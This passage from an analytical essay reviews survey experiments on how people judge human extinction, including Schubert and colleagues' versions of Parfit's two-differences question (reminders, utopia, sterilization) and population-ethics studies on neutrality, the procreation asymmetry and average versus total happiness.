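Still, the increase could have other explanations. Participants may take such a reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers want, and some people try to give that answer. The researchers put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold and said nothing about the victims. They also told participants that recovery was possible, which may have changed the beliefs of those who had assumed the survivors were doomed.

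A version with a reminder about the victims would help to resolve this. When someone at the talk suggested a version that drew more attention to suffering, Schubert said the team had not considered one. If such a version lowered the share well below the control version's 23%, we would know that reminders sway people's answers whatever they mention. A version with both reminders would be better still, because participants could weigh the two considerations without a hint about which matters more.

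Wanting to please the researchers probably doesn't fully explain the result. Each participant saw only one version and would have had to guess what the experiment was about. The reminder also didn't indicate which difference was greater. Half of the British participants and three-fifths of the Americans still chose the first difference, so any pressure to please the researchers can't have been overwhelming.

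### The utopian future

The utopian version had the largest effect. Participants read that without a catastrophe, humanity would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or depression. They also read that if a catastrophe killed 80% of people, humanity would eventually return to its original size and then enjoy the same future, but if it killed everyone, no humans would ever live again and all human knowledge and culture would be lost.

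Schubert and colleagues compare this version with the reminder. Both draw attention to the long term, but only readers of the utopian version are told that the future will be wonderful. They therefore attribute the further increase (from 50% to 77% in Britain and from 39% to 67% in the United States) to the quality of the future, and conclude that people think extinction is worse if it prevents a better future.

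That is a reasonable conclusion, but the versions differ in more than the quality of the future. The utopian version guarantees recovery, while the reminder only presents it as possible. Under the simple model above, this difference alone could change the answer of someone who puts the chance of recovery at 60%. The utopian version also explicitly mentions the loss of knowledge and culture, which may move people who care more about preserving culture than about the happiness of future generations. The researchers could have separated these effects by adding a version in which humanity is certain to recover but life stays much as it is today.

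Schubert called this description "a very strong manipulation" and said it wasn't obvious that as many people would find extinction uniquely bad if it were weaker. Hardly anyone expects a world without crime or sadness, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to what people think about losing the future they expect. The result with the reminder is probably a better guide, because the reminder let people imagine that future for themselves.

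If we assume that neither the reminder nor the promise of utopia makes anyone less likely to find extinction uniquely bad, the three versions divide the public roughly into four groups. In Britain, about 23% find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, another 27% do so if someone reminds them of the long term, and a further 26% do so only if the future is guaranteed to be wonderful. The remaining 23% choose the first difference even then. In the United States, the figures are 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%. A single explanation is unlikely to fit all of these people.

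### People who work to prevent extinction

The researchers recruited the existential-risk sample through social media groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In this sample, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version, which had no promise of a good future. The figure was 95% in the version with the promise of a utopia, but the sample was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

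Schubert and colleagues wanted to check that answers to their question are related to how people behave. They suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for devoting oneself to preventing it. But being involved in that work could also lead people to find extinction uniquely bad. Parfit's argument is well known among people who worry about existential risk, and many participants had probably met it before and knew which answer their community favours. The sample was also young and only 14% female, so it differs from the public in more than its opinions about extinction.

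The result rules out the possibility that the question's wording or numbers forced people towards the first difference, because this group should then have chosen it too.

### Neglect of the future or a considered view

People who choose the first difference without prompting may be overlooking the future, or they may think, on reflection, that the deaths of billions of living people matter more than anything that would have come later.

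Schubert and colleagues lean towards neglect as the explanation, writing that people often fail to consider the long-term consequences of extinction and that their answers do not necessarily reflect well-considered views. In a blog post about the study, they describe laypeople's views as "relatively unstable". They suspect that small changes in wording, which affect answers throughout psychology, have especially large effects here because the questions are difficult and most people have hardly thought about them.

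Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reported the findings to a wider audience for the British Psychological Society. He wrote that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad until they "go beyond their gut feeling", and that cognitive biases could partly explain why society does too little to prevent extinction. His wording implies that people choose the first difference when they haven't thought enough and the second once they have, but the evidence for this is weaker than he makes it sound.

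Schubert and colleagues gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In both Britain and the United States, people who did better on the test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, but the link was modest. Each additional point seems to have raised the odds by about 16% in Britain and a little over 20% in the United States. (The paper prints a British odds ratio of 1.6, but the coefficient beside it implies about 1.16.) The original test has three puzzles. If the researchers used that one, and a British participant who solved none had a 20% chance of finding extinction uniquely bad, one who solved all three would have had about a 28% chance. Most people who solved every puzzle would then still have chosen the first difference in the control version.

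It also isn't clear that reflection caused the difference. People who do well on the test tend to be good with numbers, and may have been less confused by a question about which of two differences is greater. They may also be more likely to have read about existential risk. Schubert and colleagues say only that their finding "could mean" that deliberation leads people to find extinction uniquely bad, and call for more research. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning some participants to think for ten minutes, or to write down arguments for both answers, before they choose.

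A simpler explanation is that most people are not total utilitarians. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total happiness, including the happiness of people who would otherwise never have existed. Anyone who thought this way and expected a long and happy future would find extinction uniquely bad straight away. Most participants didn't, so perhaps they care more about people being killed than about the size of the future.

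This seems right as a description of the unprompted answers, but it leaves out a lot as an explanation. Parfit pointed out that people who care about art and science rather than sums of happiness also have a reason to choose the second difference, and most participants didn't choose it on those grounds either. Yet when Coleman and colleagues asked about lost progress, people endorsed it as a reason, and they preferred a longer-lasting but no happier humanity when offered one. So many people value humanity's future when a question draws their attention to it, whether or not they are utilitarians.

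A considered view can also give weight to both the deaths and the loss of the future. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that future people could have a claim to exist that isn't equivalent to the claims of people already alive. They draw on Parfit's later idea that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't better for them than never existing. Someone who accepts this might think that losing the future is very bad and that killing 80% of humanity is worse. They would choose the first difference in the control version, but could still choose the second if they expected the future to be good enough. Roughly a quarter of participants seem to fit that pattern, though doubts about recovery could also produce it.

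All participants also completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, part of which measures how far people value maximizing overall welfare no matter whose it is. The reminder should work about equally well on low and high scorers if the neglect explanation is right, but mainly on high scorers if most people simply reject utilitarianism. Schubert and colleagues report the scale's results in their supplement, and in the article they relate the answers only to cognitive reflection.

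Neglect probably explains why some people choose the first difference, perhaps a quarter of the public, since about that many change their answer after a reminder. Neglect is a weaker explanation for the larger group who read the reminder and still chose the first difference. Some of them may have skimmed it, but many presumably understood that extinction would end humanity's future and still thought that the first 80% of the deaths mattered more.

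These findings don't show that people would act differently if they thought more about the future. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the public's answers could partly explain why society spends so little on preventing extinction. But while a few sentences were enough to double the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, Coleman and colleagues gave people a short course on probabilities and stakes, and it didn't change their priorities. It seems much easier to change how people compare two imaginary catastrophes than how they would divide money between healthcare and preventing extinction.

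### Whether the finding holds up

The American study repeated the British one with new participants. The pattern was the same, but the shares were somewhat lower in every version. The Oxford students gave similar answers in the two versions they read. Schubert and colleagues also mention five supplementary studies that support these findings, but don't describe them in the article. The same team did all of this work.

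Apparently no independent group has published a repeat of the two-differences question since 2019. Schubert recalled that someone else had run more informal studies, which gave much more information and ethical argument for caring about the long-term future than the reminder did. He remembered a fairly strong effect. The prompt in these studies was also one-sided, so they have the same weakness.

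Coleman and colleagues did not ask their American and Chinese participants to compare the two differences. They recommend comparing how much priority people give to preventing extinction and to preventing catastrophes that humanity would survive. Such a study could also show whether answers differ outside Britain and the United States, the only countries where members of the public have answered a version of Parfit's question in these experiments.

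## When the catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them

The zebra version probably weakens sympathy for the victims, but it also changes which species dies out. In another version by Schubert and colleagues, the victims are human, but the catastrophe sterilizes them instead of killing them.

The three outcomes in the sterilization condition were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately makes 80% of the world's population unable to have children, and one that does the same to everyone. The questions were the same as in the control version.

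In his 2018 talk, Schubert reasoned that people should feel less strongly about sterilization than about death, although humanity loses its future either way. If people choose the first difference because of the direct harm, more of them should choose the second when there is less direct harm.

### Results in Britain and the United States

The share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 47% in Britain and from 19% to 29% in the United States. The table also shows the shares among everyone who read each version, counting people who gave an unexpected ranking as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

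| Sample | Killing | Sterilization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, expected ranking only | 23% (50 of 213) | 47% (97 of 208) | 23 points |
| Britain, everyone | 19% (50 of 257) | 38% (97 of 252) | 19 points |
| United States, expected ranking only | 19% (27 of 144) | 29% (44 of 153) | 10 points |
| United States, everyone | 16% (27 of 164) | 26% (44 of 167) | 10 points |

The gaps barely shrink when everyone counts, so the exclusion of people with an unexpected ranking can't explain the result.

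The rankings also suggest that few participants welcomed a catastrophe that sterilizes 80% of people as a remedy for overcrowding. If many had, unexpected rankings should have been more common in the sterilization version than in the killing version. They were equally common in Britain (17% in both) and slightly less common in the United States (8% compared with 12%).

The British gap is far too large to be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data, runs from 14 to 32 points.

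### How close the American result is to significance

The American gap narrowly missed statistical significance, with a *p*-value of 0.059 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers used a chi-squared test with a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more cautious because it approximates whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Many statisticians consider the correction too cautious, and without it the same counts give a *p*-value of about 0.043.

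If one more American had chosen the second difference in the sterilization version (45 instead of 44), the result would have been significant even with the correction (*p* = 0.045). The result is also significant with the correction if we count everyone who read the two versions (*p* = 0.040), because slightly more people gave the expected ranking in the sterilization version.

These recalculations don't make the American result a clear success, because researchers pre-register their plans to avoid picking an analysis after seeing the data. But 0.059 isn't evidence that sterilization makes no difference to Americans, either. The confidence interval for the American gap runs from just above 0 to about 20 points, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly as large as the one in Britain.

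The American study was too small to be conclusive. Researchers need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 29%. The two American groups had 144 and 153 people, which gave the study only about an even chance. The British groups, with a little over 200 people each, would also have been too small to detect a 10-point gap reliably. The British study detected a difference because the gap there was more than twice as large.

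It isn't clear whether the effect is weaker in the United States. The difference between the two countries' gaps is borderline when measured in percentage points (*p* is about 0.05). It could easily be due to chance (*p* is about 0.16) when we instead measure how much sterilization multiplies the odds of choosing the second difference, which allows for the lower American starting point. If the true gap is the same in both countries, the best combined estimate is about 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 11 to 24.

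People who know the study only from summaries may have a more confident impression of the sterilization result. Schubert presented only the British percentages in his talk and said that the American study had "yielded similar results". Warren also gave only the British figures for the sterilization version. The American results were similar overall, but they differed most on the sterilization version. In Britain it had about as large an effect as the zebra version and the reminder of long-term consequences, whereas in the United States it had the smallest effect of all the versions.

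### How less harm can make extinction stand out more

More people find extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe does less harm. These judgments are consistent, and putting some invented numbers into the earlier model shows why.

Let *d* be the direct harm for each percent of people the catastrophe strikes, so the earlier *D* is 100*d*. Let *F* again be the loss of the future. If humanity is certain to recover when 20% of people escape, the first difference is 80*d* and the second is 20*d* + *F*, so extinction is uniquely bad when *F* is greater than 60*d*. The total badness of extinction is 100*d* + *F*.

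Suppose *d* is 1 for killing and 0.5 for sterilization. The table shows how three imaginary people would answer if they agreed about direct harm but differed in how much they cared about the future.

| Loss of the future (*F*) | Killing: first and second difference | Killing everyone: total | Sterilization: first and second difference | Sterilizing everyone: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 and 30 | 110 | 40 and 20 | 60 |
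| 40 | 80 and 60 | 140 | 40 and 50 | 90 |
| 70 | 80 and 90 | 170 | 40 and 80 | 120 |

All three people think that killing everyone is worse than sterilizing everyone, and by the same amount. The person in the first row chooses the first difference in both versions, and the person in the last row chooses the second in both. The person in the middle row chooses the first difference when people die and the second when they become infertile. For this person to find extinction uniquely bad, the loss of the future must exceed 60 when people die, but only 30 when they become infertile. Infertility can therefore be less bad overall while the loss of the future makes up a larger share of the harm.

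If everyone reasoned like this, about 53% of the British participants would resemble the person in the first row, 23% the person in the middle row and 23% the person in the last. In the United States, the shares would be 71%, 10% and 19%. But the experiment doesn't show how much less harmful people consider infertility than death. The value of 0.5 is made up, and someone for whom *F* is 40 would switch at any value below two-thirds.

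### What else differs between the versions

According to Schubert, sterilization reduces the direct harm without changing the loss of the future. The new wording could also affect people's answers in other ways.

Unlike the killing version, the sterilization version mentions children, which probably makes readers think of those who won't be born. It may therefore work partly as another reminder of the future. In Britain, it had almost the same effect as the explicit reminder (47% and 50%). Researchers could test this explanation by adding the reminder to both versions. If sterilization changes people's answers only by making them think about the future, the gap between the versions should then mostly disappear.

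Participants may also be more confident that humanity would recover if people were sterilized rather than killed. A catastrophe that kills 80% of people would leave the survivors with billions of bodies and a ruined economy. If it sterilizes 80%, everyone can still work, and 1.6 billion people can still have children. Suppose someone's *F* is 100, and they think humanity has a 75% chance of recovering after 80% of people die. The loss from near-extinction is then 80 for the deaths plus 25 for the risk to the future, or 105 in total. The loss from extinction is 200, so the second difference is 95 and this person chooses the first. If the same person is certain that humanity would recover from the sterilization of 80%, the first difference falls to 80 and the second rises to 120, even if being made infertile is as bad as being killed. Stating in both versions that humanity recovers would remove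 this explanation.

Sterilizing everyone also harms people who are already alive in a way that sterilizing only some of them does not. If a fifth of people can still have children, the rest can be aunts, teachers or adoptive parents, and there will be younger people to look after them when they are old. They lose all of this if nobody can have children. Sterilizing the last 20% may therefore do much more than a quarter of the harm of sterilizing the first 80%. So even someone with a person-affecting view, who gives no weight to the unborn, could choose the second difference in the sterilization version. This harm doesn't arise in the killing version, because everyone dies at once and nobody is left to grow old without younger people.

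The wording probably weakens the effect in at least one way, because the sterilization version never states that humanity would go extinct. Extinction is obvious when a catastrophe kills everyone, but readers have to infer it from universal sterility, and some may not. Others may expect scientists to find a cure in the decades that remain, or to use frozen embryos. These readers don't see extinction as certain, which makes them more likely to choose the first difference. A version that stated the extinction and ruled out any cure might have produced a larger gap.

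So the British result is good evidence that people judge the two kinds of catastrophe differently, but weaker evidence about why. Less sympathy for the victims is a natural explanation, especially since the zebra version found a difference in the same direction, and zebras don't make anyone think about human children. But much of the gap could come from the mention of children or from hopes of recovery.

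### People who still chose the first difference

More than half of the British participants and seven in ten Americans still thought the first difference was greater when nobody died. In the model, anyone who minded losing the future even slightly would choose the second difference if infertility did no direct harm. Most participants, then, evidently either thought infertility did some direct harm or didn't mind losing the future.

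Perhaps they count lost parenthood as a grave harm. Many people want children more than almost anything else, and the catastrophe takes that possibility away from billions of them without their consent. Someone who gives infertility a *d* of 0.9 would find extinction uniquely bad only if *F* were above 54, which is nearly as high as the threshold for killing. The participants averaged 37 years old in both countries, so having children would have been a practical question for many of them.

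The harm of sterilization also varies more from person to person than the harm of death. A woman of 70 loses no chance of having a child, a couple in their thirties may lose the family they were planning, and a child of ten won't understand the loss for years. People who think mainly of the couple will see far more harm in the catastrophe than people who average over the whole population. Researchers could test the role of lost parenthood by asking participants whether they want children (or more children). This explanation would gain support if those who do were more likely to choose the first difference, but only in the sterilization version.

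Some participants may instead care little about losing the future. Few are likely to give it no weight, since *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola et al., 2022) found that people consider it good to create new happy people. But if infertility does substantial harm, someone with a small *F* would still choose the first difference. People who just notice that 80 is more than 20 would also choose it, as they would in every other version.

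### Which ending people consider worse

Each participant in the British experiment read only one version, so nobody compared death with infertility. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that people think sterilizing everyone is worse than killing everyone, or even nearly as bad.

In the model, the answers depend only on the ratio of *F* to *d*. Multiplying both by ten makes the catastrophe ten times as bad but doesn't change whether *F* is greater than 60*d*. We therefore can't tell from a person's answer how bad the catastrophe is overall.

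Someone who thinks infertility is the worse ending can also give the same answers. Suppose reading about infertility makes the loss of the future seem much greater, so that *F* is 100 in the sterilization version and 40 in the killing version. With the same values of *d* as before, sterilizing everyone has a total badness of 150, compared with 140 for killing everyone. This person still switches from the first difference to the second, like the person in the middle row of the table.

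Most people would probably say that killing everyone is worse than sterilizing everyone, since it ends eight billion lives early and humanity loses the same future either way. A minority might prefer a sudden end to decades of decline. But apparently no published study has asked people to compare the two endings. In Coleman and colleagues' comparison of painful and painless extinction, the painless kind could still involve killing everyone. The YouGov poll listed a global inability to have children among the causes of extinction, but it measured concern, which also depends on how likely people think each cause is.

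Schubert and colleagues asked their 71 participants focused on existential risk, but not the public, three questions that weighed direct harm against the loss of humanity's future. One outcome was a catastrophe that kills half of the world's population, after which humanity recovers and lives on for a very long time. The other was painless extinction. Participants said which they would rather prevent, which of two political parties they would support if each worked to reduce one of these risks, and which risk government leaders ought to reduce. The term "painless extinction" doesn't specify whether anyone is killed.

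Researchers could ask the public a similar question, whether it would be worse to kill 80% of people or to sterilize everyone. Humanity would recover from the killing, while sterilization would end humanity without anyone dying early. In the model, someone with an *F* of 40 would consider sterilizing everyone worse (90 against 80), but someone with an *F* of 10 would consider killing 80% worse (80 against 60). Researchers could then vary the death toll until people found the two outcomes equally bad, which for the person with an *F* of 40 would happen at 90%. The answers would give a rough measure of how bad people consider an extinction without killing. Participants would need to be told that humanity recovers from the killing, since otherwise a higher death toll would also make extinction more likely.

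### Chosen childlessness and slow decline

The catastrophe in the experiment is sudden and involuntary, so the results are little help in predicting what people would think if everyone chose not to have children or if births gradually declined.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organization, describes a world in which everyone chooses not to have children. Everyone thinks this is for the best, nobody regrets it, and society looks after people in old age, perhaps with robots without feelings. The example removes most of the harms that remain in the sterilization version, including lost parenthood, lack of consent and neglect in old age.

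It also shows why people need not object to extinction more strongly when a larger share of them find it uniquely bad. If 80% of people happily choose not to have children, this may do no harm. The first difference would then be zero, and anyone who regretted the end of humanity even slightly would have to choose the second as the larger. Nearly everyone might find this kind of extinction uniquely bad while considering it far less bad than a massacre. Other people might say that nothing bad had happened in either case, because a future that nobody wants is no loss. We can't infer from the sterilization results how many people would take each view.

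*The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes a slow version, in which a disease reduces human fertility, fewer and fewer people are born, and humanity dies out within a couple of generations. In the alternative, international cooperation leads scientists to a cure. This scenario would be useful in a survey because the extinction is gradual but still involuntary. If answers changed, researchers could attribute the change to the slower pace rather than to people's consent. To learn how people judge falling birth rates, they would also need a version in which people choose to have smaller families.

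In *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* in Daily Nous, Torres invited professors and students to take a survey of about 50 questions. One aim was to find out how much the circumstances of extinction matter, and whether it makes a difference if extinction is "100-percent voluntary". The results don't appear to have been published, and they would be a poor guide to public opinion.

One reader of the announcement noticed that the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good" is ambiguous. It can mean that such a world would be good in itself, or that it would be better than a world with people in it. Surveys of the public would have the same problem if they asked whether it would be bad for humanity to die out childless. Some people might answer by considering whether anyone in that world suffers, and others by comparing it with a world where children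 are still being born.

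## Whether people count it as a loss that future people are never born

Someone who thinks it is good to create happy people has a reason to regret extinction by infertility, even if everyone alive comes to terms with having no children. Someone who thinks creating happy people is neither good nor bad won't count the missing lives as a loss. On that view, infertility harms only the living, as far as happiness goes.

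### Neutrality and the asymmetry

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the second view in 1973, in a line quoted by Caviola et al., by saying that we want people to be happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes his example of a couple who stay childless because they think their own lives will be better that way. Many people think the couple do nothing wrong, and that the happiness their child would have had gives them no moral reason, even a slight one, to have the child. Few would find it as acceptable for a couple to knowingly have a child whose life would be miserable, so neutrality has a lower limit. It may also have an upper limit, above which a life would be good enough to give some reason to create it.

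The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have a reason not to create a child whose life would be bad, but no reason to create a child just because its life would be good. In a weaker version, we do have a reason to create a child whose life would be good, but it is weaker than the reason not to create one whose life would be bad.

Philosophers have often assumed that most people find the asymmetry intuitive. Aaron (2022) notes in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that several philosophers defend it by taking its appeal for granted and looking for a theory that fits. He adds that if the asymmetry is true, our reasons for avoiding extinction might be significantly weaker.

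### Adding one person to a world

Caviola et al. tested both ideas most directly in two of their nine experiments, all with American participants. (The paper gives a total of 5,776 people, but the recruitment figures for the nine experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.)

In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neutral, neither happy nor unhappy overall. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In the other experiment, 369 people imagined either an empty world or one with 10 billion neutral people. A happy new person would live in the greatest bliss imaginable, and an unhappy one in the worst suffering imaginable.

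| World before the addition | Happy person added | Neutral person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought that a happy person made the world better and that an unhappy person made it worse by about the same amount. These average answers fit neither neutrality nor the asymmetry. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to count for more.

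The averages don't show how many people hold either view. In the million-person world, the average and spread for the happy person would be the same if 53% of participants had chosen 6 and everyone else had chosen 4, the neutral answer. In the world of 10 billion, 37% choosing 6 and 63% choosing 4 would match the reported average and nearly match the spread. Neutrality could therefore be common, and even the majority view in the most crowded world, without showing up in these figures. The researchers have posted their data, so the number of participants who chose each answer can be checked.

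The newcomer mattered about twice as much in an empty world as in one with 10 billion people. Caviola et al. suggest that participants may have been thinking about average happiness, which the newcomer alone determines in an empty world but barely changes in a populated one. The ratings for the empty world also can't reflect the joy a happy person brings to family and friends, because nobody else lives there.

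### Reasons to have a child

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2019) asked participants about a couple with two children who can't decide whether to have a third. Participants judged whether various facts would be an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. These facts included that the child would have an especially happy life, or an especially unhappy one. A first group of 232 Americans chose among those three answers, and a second group of 186 used a nine-point scale.

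| What counts as a reason | Three answers | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both a good life and a bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only a bad life (the asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only a good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

So about a fifth of participants thought a child's happiness was irrelevant, and most of them held the asymmetry. The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the first group, 80% of those who judged the bad life first counted both facts, compared with 68% of those who judged the good life first. The difference came mainly from people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Spears thinks some people are drawn to the asymmetry at first but give it up when they compare the two cases.

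In a further experiment, he told each participant how good the child's life would be, on a scale from 0 to 10. The better the life, the more people called it a reason to have the child. But Aaron points out that even for the best possible life, the share reached only about 47%, far below the about 78% who had counted a happy life as a reason in the earlier experiments.

A change in the wording may explain part of that gap. The option "ethically irrelevant" now came with a remark that the fact might still matter to the couple for non-moral reasons. People who felt that a child's happiness mattered, but were unsure it mattered morally, could comfortably choose that option. Participants also saw only one quality of life, so they could not compare a happy child with a miserable one.

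Aaron argues that even the people who called a happy life a reason to have a child may not have meant what Spears takes them to mean. A happy child would bring joy to the rest of the family. Because the couple are undecided, they may also worry that the child would be ill or take attention from their other children. News that the child will be happy removes some of these worries, or makes the others less important, without being a reason in its own right. Participants who thought this way had no suitable answer to choose and would probably have called it a reason in favour. Some may also have had religious reasons for wanting people to have children.

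Spears had tried to deal with part of this by telling half of another 264 participants that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, but this made no difference to their answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know that everyone else would be equally well off, and might still worry about neglecting their duties to the children they already have.

His objections apply much less to the empty-world experiment, in which there are no parents, no siblings and no worries to remove. But participants in that experiment judged whether the world would be better, not whether anyone has a reason to make it better. Someone could agree that a world with one more happy child is better and still think Broome's couple have no reason to have the child.

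Some evidence also suggests that people care which child benefits. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* asked 93 people, nearly all American, to choose between mosquito control and contraception as ways to prevent the birth defects that the Zika virus causes. Mosquito control allows the same child to be born healthy, whereas contraception delays pregnancy, so a different, healthy child is born later. On average, participants leaned towards mosquito control even when both methods prevented the same number of cases, and 17% would never have switched, however many more cases contraception prevented. People who held a person-affecting view would be expected to answer this way. But some participants may have disliked asking couples to put off having children, and a philosophical explanation of the difference between the two methods did not significantly change the answers.

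### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Three more experiments by Caviola et al. asked what percentage of people in a world would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy people felt as if someone were torturing them, participants said about 76% would have to be happy. In effect, they counted each unhappy life about as heavily as three happy ones.

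Torture is arguably more intense than falling in love, so this result may not mean that people give extra weight to suffering. The researchers therefore ran a version with mild feelings and told participants that the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The average share of happy people that participants wanted fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%. So a large minority gave suffering no extra weight, and those who wanted a clear majority to be happy raised the average.

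Suffering weighs more than happiness in these experiments but not in those about adding one person, which is odd. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for The Unjournal, an organization that commissions public evaluations of research, offers an explanation that Reinstein reports in his summary. The researchers asked when a world would be positive overall, but never when it would be negative. Suppose someone thinks a world is good if at least 60% of its people are happy, bad if at least 60% are unhappy, and neither in between. This person treats happiness and suffering alike, but would seem to give suffering extra weight if asked only when a world is good. Asking both questions would show whether people do give suffering more weight.

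People may also set a higher standard for creating a world than for approving of one. In preliminary studies by Caviola et al., participants required a larger share of happy people in a population to be willing to push a button that created it than to approve of it.

### More people or happier people

Total utilitarians consider extinction an enormous loss if future lives would be good. Averagists care only about average happiness, so for them adding people matters only if it changes the average.

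Caviola et al. asked 789 people to choose between civilizations that would last millions of years and differed only in size. If everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (5.12 on a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilization). They had little preference between 1 million and 10 million (4.33), and slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion (3.71). If everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller civilization in every comparison, and more strongly as the populations grew.

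When populations are small, much of the preference for more people may have little to do with happiness. Participants still preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 when everyone's life was exactly neutral (4.65). Perhaps a civilization of 1,000 seemed too small to be worth much. When populations were large, some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments, although the researchers had told them there were several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. When asked for the ideal size of an unhappy civilization, the median participant said 100 rather than zero. The researchers could not explain this, but suggest that people may want humanity to continue for its own sake.

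An earlier study by Spears, *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), also found mixed views. Participants ranked populations of 10 billion or "many more" people. According to Caviola et al., 46% thought the larger population was better if everyone had an excellent life, but only 35% if everyone had a good one. If everyone had a bad life, 69% preferred the smaller population. Some participants raised concerns about overpopulation, which would make them less likely to favour more people however much they valued happy lives.

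Another experiment by Caviola et al. tested whether people care more about average or total happiness. Participants compared 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale from −100 to +100 with a much larger population that was less happy. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the thousand, but preferred the thousand to a billion people at +50, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much happiness in total. The researchers asked half of the participants to follow their gut feeling and half to think carefully. Reflection moved answers towards the larger population. With a billion people at +50, for example, the average rating rose from 2.91 to 3.55, which still favoured the thousand because 4 meant that the two were equally good.

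Mistakes in arithmetic may partly explain this. In a related experiment, only about a third of participants correctly calculated the total happiness of a population. But those who answered all the comprehension questions correctly had similar preferences.

### Whether the answers depend on the options

Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on which populations they can choose from. Reinstein quotes him asking whether people who prefer one population to another would still do so if a third were available. For example, someone might call it good to add happy people until they see that this can make a vast population with lives barely worth living better than a small one in bliss. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

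The paper's last experiment supports Bruers's worry. Most participants agreed in the abstract that it is good for happy people to come into existence, even if they are less happy than average (4.85, with 4 as the midpoint). But when they compared a world of 1,000 people at happiness level +100 with one that had the same people plus another 1,000 at +10, they preferred the world without the extra people, whether they answered quickly (2.71) or after reflection (3.39). The extra people had lives worth living, and the two groups would never meet, so inequality should not have been a problem. People seem to value adding a happy person when they consider that person alone, but to object when they see that the addition lowers the average.

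A second, anonymous evaluator doubts that such answers are moral intuitions. The evaluator argues that participants have no experience of choosing between populations and may answer more or less at random when the questions force them into a utilitarian framework. In several experiments, participants also had to accept the researchers' assumptions to stay in the sample. The experiment with empty and full worlds weakens this objection somewhat, because participants could say that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did. Random answers also wouldn't change so consistently with the happiness of the people in the question.

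Caviola et al. don't appear to have published a reply to the evaluation. Reinstein calls the paper a strong start but wants the surveys repeated in other countries and with other wordings. He searched for follow-up work and found none.

### What this predicts about infertility

If people value happy lives that would not otherwise exist, they should count the missing generations as part of the loss when everyone becomes infertile. They should also see the loss as greater if they expect those lives to be better. This fits Schubert and colleagues' finding that people who expect a better future rate extinction as worse.

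Whether people count it as a loss that future people are never born should also depend on how much weight they give to suffering. Let *h* be the share of future people who will be happy, and *w* the number of happy lives needed to make up for one unhappy life. On average, each future person then adds *h* − *w*(1 − *h*) to the value of the future, measured in happy lives. The table uses the weights from the experiments, with *w* = 1 for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally.

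| Weight on suffering (*w*) | 60% happy | 70% happy | 90% happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.80 |
| 1.6 | −0.04 | +0.22 | +0.74 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −0.20 | +0.60 |

Three people who all expect 70% of future people to be happy could therefore disagree about whether the missing generations are a large loss, a smaller loss or a relief. Someone with a weight of 1.6 would see a loss if they expected 70% of future people to be happy, but would be nearly indifferent if they expected 60%.

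People who hold the strict asymmetry give happy lives no weight, so to them any future with some miserable lives looks worse than no future. Caviola et al. note that some philosophers have drawn this conclusion and others dispute it. One response is that the good things in a life can make up for the bad ones without being a reason to create anyone. Aaron describes this for a single life. If happy lives can also make up for miserable ones across a whole future, a mostly happy future would be neutral rather than bad.

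Few people in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues said that extinction would be good. For most people, the happiness they expect in the future, or how much they care about culture and humanity itself, probably outweighs their concern about suffering. Others might welcome a world without people and still be horrified by forced sterilization.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* interprets the same experiments as showing that people generally hold a weak asymmetry, giving suffering more weight than happiness. This interpretation fits people's answers about whole populations better than their answers about adding one person, where they weighed happiness and suffering equally. Even if it is right, people can give priority to preventing terrible futures without wanting humanity to end.

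People who care about the average should react differently again. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average of +20, and another 100 billion would follow. If the future lives are also at +20, the total doubles but the average stays the same, so an averagist who counts everyone who ever lives would see no loss if those people were never born. If the future lives are at +30, the average rises to +25, and infertility would prevent an improvement. If they are at +10, the average falls to +15, and the averagist would rather humanity ended now, even though all those lives are worth living. So people who lean this way may not mind losing a future that is only as good as the present.

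### One extra person and the end of the species

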